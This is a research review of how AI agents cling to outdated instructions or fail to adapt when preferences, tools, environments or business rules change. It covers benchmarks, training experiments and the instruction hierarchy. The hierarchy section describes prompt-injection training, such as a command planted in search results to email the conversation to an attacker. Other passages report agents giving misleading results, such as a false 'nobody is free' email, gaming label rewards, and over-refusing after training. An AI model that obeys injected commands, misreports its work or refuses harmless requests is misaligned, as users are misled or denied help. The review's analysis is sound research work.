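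Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These low scores are less surprising because the researchers kept only questions that had been answered wrongly in five other test runs without the history, which removed questions where the obvious reply was right. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

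Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative, and the main differences are small. Models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. Both differences ran in the same direction for all 25 models, so the effect is probably real. But most of the difficulty was present even when preferences had not changed.

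The multiple-choice format may hide part of the effect. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a different set of changed preferences and found that it was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answers or chose from options. However, 82.1% of its errors were old preferences when it wrote its own answers, compared with 29.4% when it chose from options.

A smaller experiment with newer models gives better evidence that models fail to infer changed preferences. For 200 questions about such changes, Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations in the history. They also told each model to take notes on those conversations, including any changed preferences, and to answer from the notes. In a final condition, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

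| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| **Full six-month history** | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| **Only the relevant conversations** | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| **Its own notes on those conversations** | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| **The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change** | about 49% | about 69% |

Removing thousands of irrelevant turns didn't help, so the models were not simply failing to find the evidence. The added sentence helped a lot, and a paraphrase that never named the new preference helped almost as much. Even then, GPT-6 Astra was right only about half the time, which suggests that it also had trouble identifying which reply suited a known preference.

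Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when a keyword search selected ten past turns for the model to read. The search retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size retrieved it for 22.1%. A message about a promotion has few words in common with a question about being respected or liked, so a search for similar text tends to miss it.

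The expected answers are open to question, since plenty of chief executives enjoy a Socratic argument. To check them, three annotators read the old preference and the user's messages about the event, then chose the new preference from the five values. A majority picked the expected one in 86.7% of 60 cases, so the inference is usually reasonable once somebody points to the event. But the annotators did not have to find the event in six months of conversation, so 86.7% is not a human score on the benchmark.

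The same project also collected evidence from real people, which supports assistants being more cautious about adapting. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated preferences that they thought a planned experience might affect, both before it and about two weeks later. Only 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences by the study's measure, which required two to five of six ratings to move by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that changed its behaviour after every event would therefore usually be wrong. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions concern a changed preference. After a promotion, it may often be sensible to ask the user whether she still wants the Socratic style, but the benchmark doesn't allow this because it offers only five ready-made replies.

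### When a remark takes back an earlier hint

A speaker can indirectly withdraw a suggestion within a sentence or two, so a long history can't explain a model's failure to revise in such cases. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, studied this through implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating. For example, Bo offers to help, and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then cancels the suggestion by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now. An agent in Bo's position should check with Cai before ordering anything.

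The researchers assembled 271 such items, which a trained linguist checked, and scored models in three ways. A model recognises an implicature if it rates the suggested belief as more probable than its opposite. It recognises a cancellation if that probability falls after the second remark. It updates its belief if it does both on the same item. The combined measure is useful because a fall from 40% to 35% counts as recognising the cancellation, even though the model never accepted the belief.

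This standard is still lenient, because a fall from 95% to 94% would count as an update, and an agent that was 94% sure would presumably still buy the drinks. Even so, models did worse than people. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising some types of implicature, but models did particularly badly on those from natural conversation, where they struggled to beat chance. When a model misses what a person implied, it has no new information to prompt a revision.

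Even when the second remark explicitly negated the belief, Qwen 3 32B Thinking still recognised fewer cancellations than people did. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also found that models could often identify an implicature without seeing the context or the remark that produced it. Some of the models' correct answers may therefore be guesses about what is generally likely, based little on what the speaker said.

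### When the system prompt misdescribes the user

A system prompt can describe the user incorrectly, so that the user's own messages conflict with a higher-ranking instruction. A description that was wrong from the start is not strictly stale, but the agent faces much the same decision as it would if a children's product had gained adult users since someone wrote the prompt.

A small exploratory experiment from 2026 tested whether agents adapt when the system prompt misdescribes the user. In one scenario, the prompt asked for a warm, friendly helper for young children, but the user was an adult comparing pension providers. Other prompts misstated the user's expertise or command of English. One model played the user and was supposed to reveal the mismatch only indirectly, and another judged whether the agent had adapted.

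The replies showed four patterns. Sometimes the agent gave no sign of noticing the mismatch and followed the prompt throughout. Sometimes it remarked in its written reasoning that a message was surprisingly complex for a beginner in English, but went on treating the user as a beginner. In the pension case, DeepSeek v4 Pro recognised that it was talking to an adult with household finances to sort out, but explained them in terms meant for a child. Sometimes the agent noticed the mismatch and adapted, mainly when the prompt was wrong about the user's expertise and hardly ever when it was wrong about age or language level.

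Users in the expertise scenarios usually asked for more or less advanced information, so an agent that seemed to have revised its view of the user may only have been answering the question. The experiment was also small. It included only 16 scenarios, of which DeepSeek v4 Pro completed seven, and tested only one other model, Llama 3.3 70B. The automated judges sometimes counted a response to an explicit request as adaptation, and the model playing the user sometimes made such requests when it was supposed to give only hints. Three of the four patterns also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its reply. The results are best read as a list of things that can happen, without any indication of how often.

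It also leaves open which pattern was right. A company that runs a children's helper may want simple, gentle language whoever seems to be typing, because a child could easily fool an agent that drops its restrictions whenever a user sounds like an adult. The same company would probably not want pension advice written as a children's story. An agent could meet both preferences by saying that the service is for children and that the user should look elsewhere for help with a pension.

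## What happens when the environment changes and nobody tells the agent?

A tool, file format or business rule can change without anyone telling the agent, which then finds out only through errors and odd results. In one broad test of such changes, the success rates of seven models fell by more than a third on average. The weaker models often noticed that something was wrong but didn't work out what.

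In most such tests, the goal stays correct and only a method or an assumption fails. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool is not following an instruction, so these tests measure adaptation in general and are only indirectly relevant to obedience. They are relevant because an agent also has to notice contrary evidence and work out its cause to discover that a written instruction is out of date.

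### The same task in an altered environment

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has an instruction, an environment containing files and programs, and automatic tests that decide whether the agent succeeded. Their system, AGNI, changes only the environment of an existing task.

GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times. AGNI lists the assumptions behind GPT-5.5's attempts that the instruction does not guarantee, such as a certain folder being writable. It alters the task to break one of these assumptions and writes a new solution that handles the change. AGNI keeps the pair of tasks only if the new solution passes the altered task, the original reference solution fails it, and GPT-5.5 passes it at least once in eight fresh attempts.

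In one task, the agent has to count the log lines that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. In the altered version, the logs use UTF-16, an encoding that puts a zero byte next to each of those letters, so an ordinary text search finds nothing. The records and the correct counts are unchanged.

Singh and colleagues define two measures:

- adaptation gap = success on the original task − success on the altered task
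- recovery fraction = (success when told of the change − success when not told) ÷ adaptation gap

GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, succeeded in 94.5% of attempts at the original tasks and 61.9% at the altered ones, so its adaptation gap is 94.5 − 61.9 = 32.6 percentage points. The table covers the largest of three evaluation sets, with 140 pairs and five attempts per task. The last column is the gap divided by the original success rate.

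| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| **Kimi-2.6** | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| **Grok-4.20** | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
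| **Mistral-Large-3** | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |
| **Average** | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |

Models that do better on the original tasks don't always adapt better. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but trailed them by about 12 points on the altered ones. Average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on one of the other two sets and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the other.

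These figures do not estimate how often a change would make an agent fail in ordinary use, because AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution. Requiring GPT-5.5 to succeed at least once may also favour it over the other models, although the changes target its assumptions.

The agent also starts in the altered environment and never sees the original, so its context contains no earlier success to repeat. The assumption that fails comes from its training, such as the assumption that log files use a common encoding. AGNI therefore tests whether an agent can give up a prior expectation, but provides little evidence about whether it can drop a habit it formed during the job.

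### Noticing a problem and finding its cause

When the instruction stated the change but gave no advice on how to handle it, agents recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Applied to the average gap, that is about 22 points, which would raise success from 53.4% to roughly 75%. The remaining loss reflects how hard the work is in the changed environment, even when the agent knows about the change.

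The records of the agents' attempts suggest that they don't simply fail to notice changes. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label when each agent recognised something unexpected, diagnosed the changed condition, and successfully revised its method.

| Share of attempts that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised** | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| **Diagnosed** | 78.5% | 55.3% |
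| **Revised** | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem equally often. GPT-5.5 then nearly always found the cause and a way around it, while Grok-4.20 failed to find the cause in many attempts. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variant of it, in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Fixes also seem to work better after a diagnosis. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the time when it revised its method after diagnosing the problem, compared with 20% when it revised without a diagnosis.

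Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning switched off and GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, which confounds the comparison. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest gap, so reasoning effort can't explain the whole difference.

Even strong models sometimes accepted a wrong result when no error message appeared. In one attempt at the log task, GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious, repeated nearly the same search, and reported the zeros. In one of its attempts, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding, and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8.

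A tool's status report can mislead an agent in the same way. In another task, the agent had to restore an updated biography to a website, but Git, the program that tracks versions of the files, had automatically reused an earlier decision to keep the old text. Kimi-2.6 recognised this in both of its attempts. In one it retrieved the new biography, but in the other it saved the old one because Git listed the conflict as resolved. The second attempt comes close to over-adherence, since the agent had the request and the contrary evidence in its context and still deferred to an outdated decision. However, Git had reapplied that decision automatically, and nobody had instructed the agent to respect it.

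### What training changes

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attempt at a task passed the tests. The main method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of successes lost |
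|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| **GRPO, ordinary tasks** | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| **ECHO, ordinary tasks** | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| **GRPO, ordinary and altered versions** | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| **The same, with labelled actions** | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Ordinary training with GRPO made the model better at both kinds of task but widened the gap between them. The model still lost about 80% of its successes when the environment changed, so it had become more competent without becoming proportionately more adaptable. ECHO lost a smaller share, although its gap was also wider than the untrained model's. Training on altered environments more than doubled success in new ones compared with ordinary GRPO, without reducing success on the original tasks.

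In the last row, the model also had to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Requesting these labels only in the prompt, after training, raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, while training with them raised it to 37.9%.

Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. The model learned to produce these labels more often, and the share of failures followed by one within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the labels did not make it adapt. Success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%, and many more commands failed.

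The benefits of training also carried over only weakly to a harder set of tasks, where success in altered environments rose from 2.7% after ordinary GRPO to 5.0% after training on both versions.

### A tool that works and then stops

Ye's set-shifting test, the tool-use version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, changes the environment mid-job, after the agent has had time to settle into a routine. In the main version, the agent schedules meetings over 90 turns. It has three equivalent groups of tools for looking up free times, but only one group works at a time. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65, and a call to any other group returns only a failure notice.

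Ye measures accuracy by calculating the share of look-up calls that go to the working group after each change, then multiplying the shares. If an agent sends half its calls to the working group after the first change and a quarter after the second, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. One bad stretch therefore lowers the score for the whole run.

Models can score low for two different reasons. Some commit to one group and leave out the working one, which Ye calls concentration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often did this. When a group that had never worked before became the right one, it left that group out of 34% of turns and completed the task in 66%. Others keep calling the working group but call the rest too, which Ye calls retention. GPT-5.5 sent only a quarter of its calls to the newly working group, yet completed the task in 87% of turns. Its low accuracy came largely from redundant calls, which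 add time and expense but often don't affect the result.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similar pattern in six runs after the same kind of change. It completed 99% of turns, although only 34% of its calls went to the working group.

Not every failure was perseveration in the strict sense. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had clearly settled on the second group in 12 of 16 runs, and whenever it missed the third group in those runs, it went back to the second. MiMo-V2.5 had settled on it in only 2 of 16, so it mostly failed to form a habit.

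In one run, MiMo-V2.5 had to find a Tuesday morning slot just after the third group had become the working one. It doubled its number of calls but never tried that group. It took the failures to mean that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email saying so. The email would have misinformed the recipient about people's calendars, with no hint that a tool had broken.

Clearer failure messages helped little. When Ye replaced the bare notice with one saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, accuracy barely changed for either GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though there were only five runs for the first and four for the second. Singh and colleagues' agents improved much more when told about a change, but their instructions described it before they started work. An agent told only that one tool is unavailable doesn't learn that the whole group has failed or where to look next.

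Ye then added a short policy to the system prompt, instructing the agent to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently, switch to a different group as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups.

| Model | Accuracy, default prompt | Accuracy, adaptive prompt | Turns without the working group, default | Turns without the working group, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
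| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| **MiMo-V2.5** | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The last two columns cover periods in which a previously unused group had become the working one. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but this overstates the practical benefit because the prompt forbids the mixing that had lowered the score. The drop in missed turns, which occurred in both stronger models, is better evidence that the prompt helped. The two weaker models hardly benefited, but four models are too few to show that capability is the reason.

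The adaptive prompt is itself an initial instruction. Because it specified how to treat feedback and did not name a tool to use, the stronger models adapted to change by following it closely.

The wording of tool descriptions also affected how widely agents searched. In a version of the test with five cloud-storage providers, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when the descriptions presented the providers as complementary, but only about one when the descriptions presented them as rivals. Calling fewer providers helped only when the agent picked one that worked. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite also called fewer, but often picked the wrong one.

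### Business rules that change during the work

In 36.3% of episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents described a rule exactly the same way before and after it changed. Wang and colleagues did not count repeated decisions, and the agents never had a written rule to follow. In October 2026, Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Mitigating Autonomous Agent Policy Inertia Through Centralized Rule-Drift Verification* misreported this figure, saying that agents repeat outdated decisions in over a third of cases when business rules change partway through a workflow.

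The agents work on simulated cases in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Each case has eight numerical fields, and the agent chooses one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule uses three of the fields to determine the best action. To learn the rule, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases before each batch of eight real ones and see how well every action would have done. The rule changes without notice after the fifth, sixth or seventh of twelve batches. The new rule replaces one of the three fields with another and reverses the effect of a second.

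Scores are scaled so that random choices average 0% and perfect choices score 100%. The best of the eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 67.3% overall, and GPT-6-Sol scored 61.9%. Two models never rose much above chance. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level. So agents adapt somewhat, but seven or fewer batches were not enough for a full recovery.

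Before the change, only 23.8% of descriptions of the rule named exactly the right three fields. Many agents that left their description unchanged were therefore repeating one that had been wrong or incomplete from the start, rather than holding on to something they had learned. The rate of unchanged descriptions also varied widely between models, from 12.1% of episodes for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna, so a single figure for all agents would be misleading.

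In one production-scheduling episode, an agent kept a belief despite evidence it had collected against it. A rising rate of output on the production line initially called for less intervention, but after the environment changed, it called for more. GPT-6-Sol ran two test cases that differed only in this trend, and the results indicated the reversal. It then chose the strongest intervention for a case with sharply falling output, where a much milder one was best. Its final description correctly named the new relevant field but still said that rising output called for less intervention.

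Every model found reversals, where a field's effect changes direction, harder to identify than replacements, where different fields start to matter. Across models, agents identified 33.5% of replacements and 10.8% of reversals. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents find it harder to revise what they have already learned about a field. The scoring also contributes to the gap, since an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change. Some reversals may also seem implausible, such as when a line that is speeding up needs more intervention.

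Requiring agents to run more test cases did not improve their average score. Leaving past cases and their results in the context helped most models, even though some of those cases predated the change. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which almost stopped repeating earlier tests to see whether the answers had changed, and its score fell by about four points.

Written business rules add a difficulty, because an old rule may still apply. *BizAgentBench* (2026) gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an incident from before it lapsed. An agent that always preferred the newest document would wrongly refuse the claim. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) could expose a similar mistake, because it reruns agents on the same customer-support tickets after a company revises its rules and separately scores tickets under changed, unchanged and new rules.

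The agent may also have no access to the new rule. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial company whose compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. A human had to approve the new text before it reached the agent's document store, and until then the agent kept retrieving the old policy and requiring the check. An auditor would see the agent applying an outdated rule, but the agent was not over-adhering, because nothing in its context showed that the policy had changed. The remedy was to send affected cases to human reviewers until the new text was approved.

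### A puzzle in which disruption sometimes helped

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of change in a grid game. The agent sees only a small area around itself and must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to a fixed landmark every 50 steps, and at step 100 the agent's actions become less reliable or more expensive. Its observations can also be wrong.

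| Games won | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These low scores are weak evidence about how agents adapt to unannounced change. The prompt includes a warning that the world may change, and a log of recent events records the shifts. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models' wins took 23 to 43 steps on average, so a typical win ended before the first forced move. Even on the largest grid, their average winning game ended before step 100. Hidden rules, a limited view and unreliable observations would make the game hard even if nothing changed.

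Testing one disturbance at a time is more informative in principle. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the moves acted as free exploration by taking the agent away from unproductive paths. GPT-5 mini did better when the moves were rarer, which suggests it relied more on completing a plan. With only five games per setting, either pattern could be partly luck.

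### An assigned persona and fifty rounds of feedback

In the test closest to an initial instruction, the environment stayed the same in most conditions while the model kept receiving new evidence. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds and let it stop at any point. The system prompt assigned the model the persona of a rich, middle-income or poor person. The model was never told the odds. One machine had a 35% chance of paying double the stake, for an average return of 70 cents per dollar bet.

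The persona largely determined how long the model played. The rich persona played an average of 1.1 rounds, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4, and this order held on all three machines. The model also rated the risk in each round from 0 to 100. For the poor persona, the correlation between round number and rating was 0.032, so the ratings barely moved as wins and losses accumulated. Dubedy concludes that a prior set by the first prompt can persist through a long session of feedback.

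The difference in playing time is weak evidence of over-adherence, because the personas had different goals and starting money. The rich persona had $10,000 and instructions to preserve its wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor one had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks to improve its situation. Stopping almost at once was a sensible way to follow the first set of instructions, and continuing to play was at least a plausible way to follow the second.

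The flat risk ratings are also weaker evidence against the model than they seem. Two of the three machines had fixed odds, so a reasonable estimate should stabilize. The model labeled the 35% machine "likely biased" in only 2% of rounds and was usually uncertain, but a player would need many rounds to detect the bias. After 50 rounds, that machine produces 17.5 wins on average and a fair one 25, a difference of about two standard deviations. The third machine's chance of paying out did change, rising after each loss, and the model rated it about as fair as the 35% machine.

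## Why does the first instruction outweigh later evidence?

An agent that keeps writing `print` because of an outdated line in CLAUDE.md probably persists for a different reason than one that keeps calling a broken calendar tool. There are four main explanations. Training may teach a model to rank written instructions above anything it reads in files. Training may also give it habits that it follows regardless of the task. During a job, it may imitate its own earlier replies. Or it may fail to work out what the evidence means, or work it out and not act on it.

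Ranking best explains why agents follow stale instruction files, but it explains little about how they behave with broken tools. The experiments that support habit and imitation as explanations also complicate the idea that agents are too obedient, because the agents in them gave their instructions too little weight.

### Ranking of sources

OpenAI researchers developed the instruction hierarchy as a defence against prompt injection. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from a stranger. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example to treat these sources differently.

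In one kind of training example, the lower-ranked text was compatible with the higher-ranked instructions, and the model learned to follow it. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the response it would have given to the whole request. In the other kind, the lower-ranked text conflicted with the higher-ranked instructions, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen that text.

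Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in web search results conflicts with what the user wants. They planted commands in search results and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them. In their example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won a basketball game. One result contains the score, and another contains a command to email the conversation to an attacker. The model should give the score and ignore the command. The training therefore aims to make models use the facts in tool output while ignoring any commands.

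Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, present a newer OpenAI training dataset and define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down through the system, developer, user and tool roles. *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role *i*. At each step:

- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets
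- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

In the print case, CLAUDE.md arrives in a user message, so only responses that use print remain after the user step. A module that calls logging contains no instruction, so it doesn't rule out any responses. Even if the model read the module as an instruction to use logging, the procedure would discard that instruction because it conflicts with CLAUDE.md. The model uses print either way, because no step checks whether an instruction is still accurate.

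The training tasks have the same limitation. Each one combines a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a lower-ranking message from an attacker model. The attacker tests messages on the model in training to find one that makes it break the instruction. A short program then scores the reply only on whether it follows the high-ranking instruction. The lower-ranking message can therefore never be a good reason to depart from the instruction, as an honest report of changed circumstances might be.

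After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of such conflicts rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the tests were quite unlike the training tasks, so what the model learned generalised, but it can also generalise too far. When the researchers left out tasks that penalised needless refusals, the model scored 83.1% on handling harmless requests, compared with 95.0% when they included them.

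OpenAI sometimes evaluates models by an equally strict standard. In an example on its alignment blog, a developer tells a bot to answer with a single haiku "no matter what". A user then asks for three haiku to choose from, and under the grading note, any response other than one haiku fails. That is reasonable given the developer's wording, but a model graded this way gets no credit for noticing what the user needs.

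In the October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to it. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a five-level hierarchy that also puts tool output at the bottom.

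The harness determines the rank of each piece of text. Claude Code and Codex CLI both put their instruction files in user messages, while the project's code arrives as tool output. Xu and Wu report that Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a notice telling the model that it "MUST follow" the file's instructions "exactly as written". Codex CLI labels its file's contents as instructions but adds no such emphasis. It followed stale files even more often than Claude Code did, so the emphatic notice isn't necessary for the effect.

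The wording of the file matters too, because the outdated print line is still phrased as a command. A line such as "In March, the code used print for progress messages" would give the same information with a date and without a command. If the ranking explanation is right, agents would follow this version less often, but Xu and Wu did not test it.

The explanation has some gaps. It assumes that what models learn about hostile commands also affects how they treat honest facts, such as a module's use of logging. The training described above is also OpenAI's, whereas Claude Code ran an Anthropic model in the experiment. Even for OpenAI's agent, it is unclear whether the company trained GPT-6 Sol on the new dataset. Models also apply the ranking imperfectly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes cases where a model gives a user's request more weight than a conflicting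 system instruction.

A simpler possibility is that any model trained to follow instructions would obey the stale line, with or without a hierarchy. Running the stale-file projects on GPT-5-Mini before and after the hierarchy training could test this. If the trained version followed stale files no more often than the original, that would count against the ranking explanation. Another test would be to deliver the same line as tool output, where it should have much less influence if the ranking explanation is right. Neither study includes these comparisons.

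### Habits from training

A model can also learn which action usually comes next without learning to check whether it fits the task. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this in simulated environments for household chores, elementary science experiments and online shopping.

The researchers took moments from recorded runs and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. For example, if the recorded action was to select blue on a product page, the new task might require a red product. If the model still selects blue, it has kept the recorded action. They repeated this test at several points while fine-tuning seven small open models on successful runs.

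In most settings, the models kept the old action more often as fine-tuning progressed. Every version of a model received the same prompts, so the training must have caused the increase. A model trained on all three environments at once showed the same pattern.

Over the same period, the models' attention to each token of the task description fell, and their attention to the current observation rose. This is weak evidence on its own, because later parts of the context can also carry information about the task. The replacement test is stronger evidence because it measures what the models did.

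Liu and colleagues suggest that the training objective allows a shortcut. Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the recorded action, which it can do either by comparing the product with the request or by learning that shoppers who have selected every option usually press "buy". Both methods predict the recorded action equally well, so training does not favor the one that uses the request.

To remove the shortcut, they compared how well the model predicts the same recorded reply under two tasks. *L*₁ is the model's prediction loss under the original task, and *L*₂ is its loss under a similar task. A higher loss means the model assigns the reply a lower probability. If the model uses the task, the ratio ρ = *L*₂/*L*₁ should be well above 1, because "select blue" is a poor reply to a request for red. If the model ignores the task, the ratio will be close to 1.

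Their method adds a penalty whenever this ratio falls below its value at the start of fine-tuning:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ<sub>start</sub> − log ρ<sub>now</sub>)

If the ratio fell from 2 to 1.5, the penalty would be 0.3 × (log 2 − log 1.5), or about 0.09. With this method, Qwen3-8B kept the old action less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. Its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task was 47.6%, compared with 42.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain depended on choosing a similar replacement task, since a random one gave results close to ordinary fine-tuning. Reducing the shortcut also reduced the persistence, which supports the explanation, at least for small models.

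These models, however, failed to follow the only instruction they had, which was the new task, because the rest of the context suggested something else. Claude Code made nearly the opposite mistake with stale files by following the instruction and discounting the rest of the context. Someone who saw only the final action could describe both as a failure to adapt.

An earlier study, *Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found a similar habit in an agent that searches a house for an object. The study fine-tuned the agent on expert searches, then tested it in houses with similar layouts but different object locations. In 84.5% of searches, it visited rooms in a sequence like those from its training.

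This figure is weaker evidence of rigidity than it seems, because the agent couldn't know that an object had moved until it looked, and starting with the usual rooms is a sensible way to search a familiar layout. Ignoring what it saw along the way would be a more serious problem, but the figure doesn't measure that directly. Fine-tuning on expert searches is also not the only source of the repetition, since the base model, GPT-4o-mini, searched repetitively without it. Only 21% of the base model's action sequences were distinct, compared with 50% for the researchers' own method, which keeps an explicit estimate of where the object might be.

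If habits from training cause persistence, agents should persist even at the start of a job, when they have no earlier actions to repeat. The AGNI tests fit this prediction, because their agents began work in an environment that the researchers had already altered. The explanation would be less likely if persistence stayed the same throughout fine-tuning, or disappeared whenever someone cleared the agent's history.

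### Imitation of the agent's own replies

Language models are good at continuing a pattern after seeing a few examples. In a long task, an agent's own earlier replies can become those examples, so the agent tends to repeat itself. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency conversational inertia.

Their main evidence is a pattern in the model's attention. When the model writes the tenth token of a new reply, for example, it pays unusually strong attention to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. This appears as a diagonal line on a chart of attention between replies. We would expect this pattern if the model were using an old reply as a template.

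Attention to earlier replies also grew as the history got longer, while attention to user messages stayed fairly stable and attention to the system prompt fell. By this measure, the first instruction loses influence during a long job, so an agent that imitates its earlier replies can repeat itself while drifting from its instructions.

Wan and colleagues tested whether a shorter history helps by comparing three ways of managing it in eight simulated environments. One kept the full history, and another kept only the last six rounds. The third, called clipping, let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest round.

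| Average score | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipped history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models did worst with the full history, although it contained the most information. That is hard to explain if the agents were using the history mainly as evidence. But the scores alone don't show that imitating earlier replies caused the problem, because shortening the history also removes old observations and makes the prompt shorter. The full history also helped in some cases, such as household chores, where GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with the full history and 54.5 with the clipped one.

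The researchers then trained models to resist imitation. At each step of a job, they had a model choose one action with the full history and another with only the recent part. When the two actions differed, they trained the model to prefer the one chosen with only the recent part. This doesn't require knowing which action was better, because the method relies on the assumption that the action based on less history contains less imitation.

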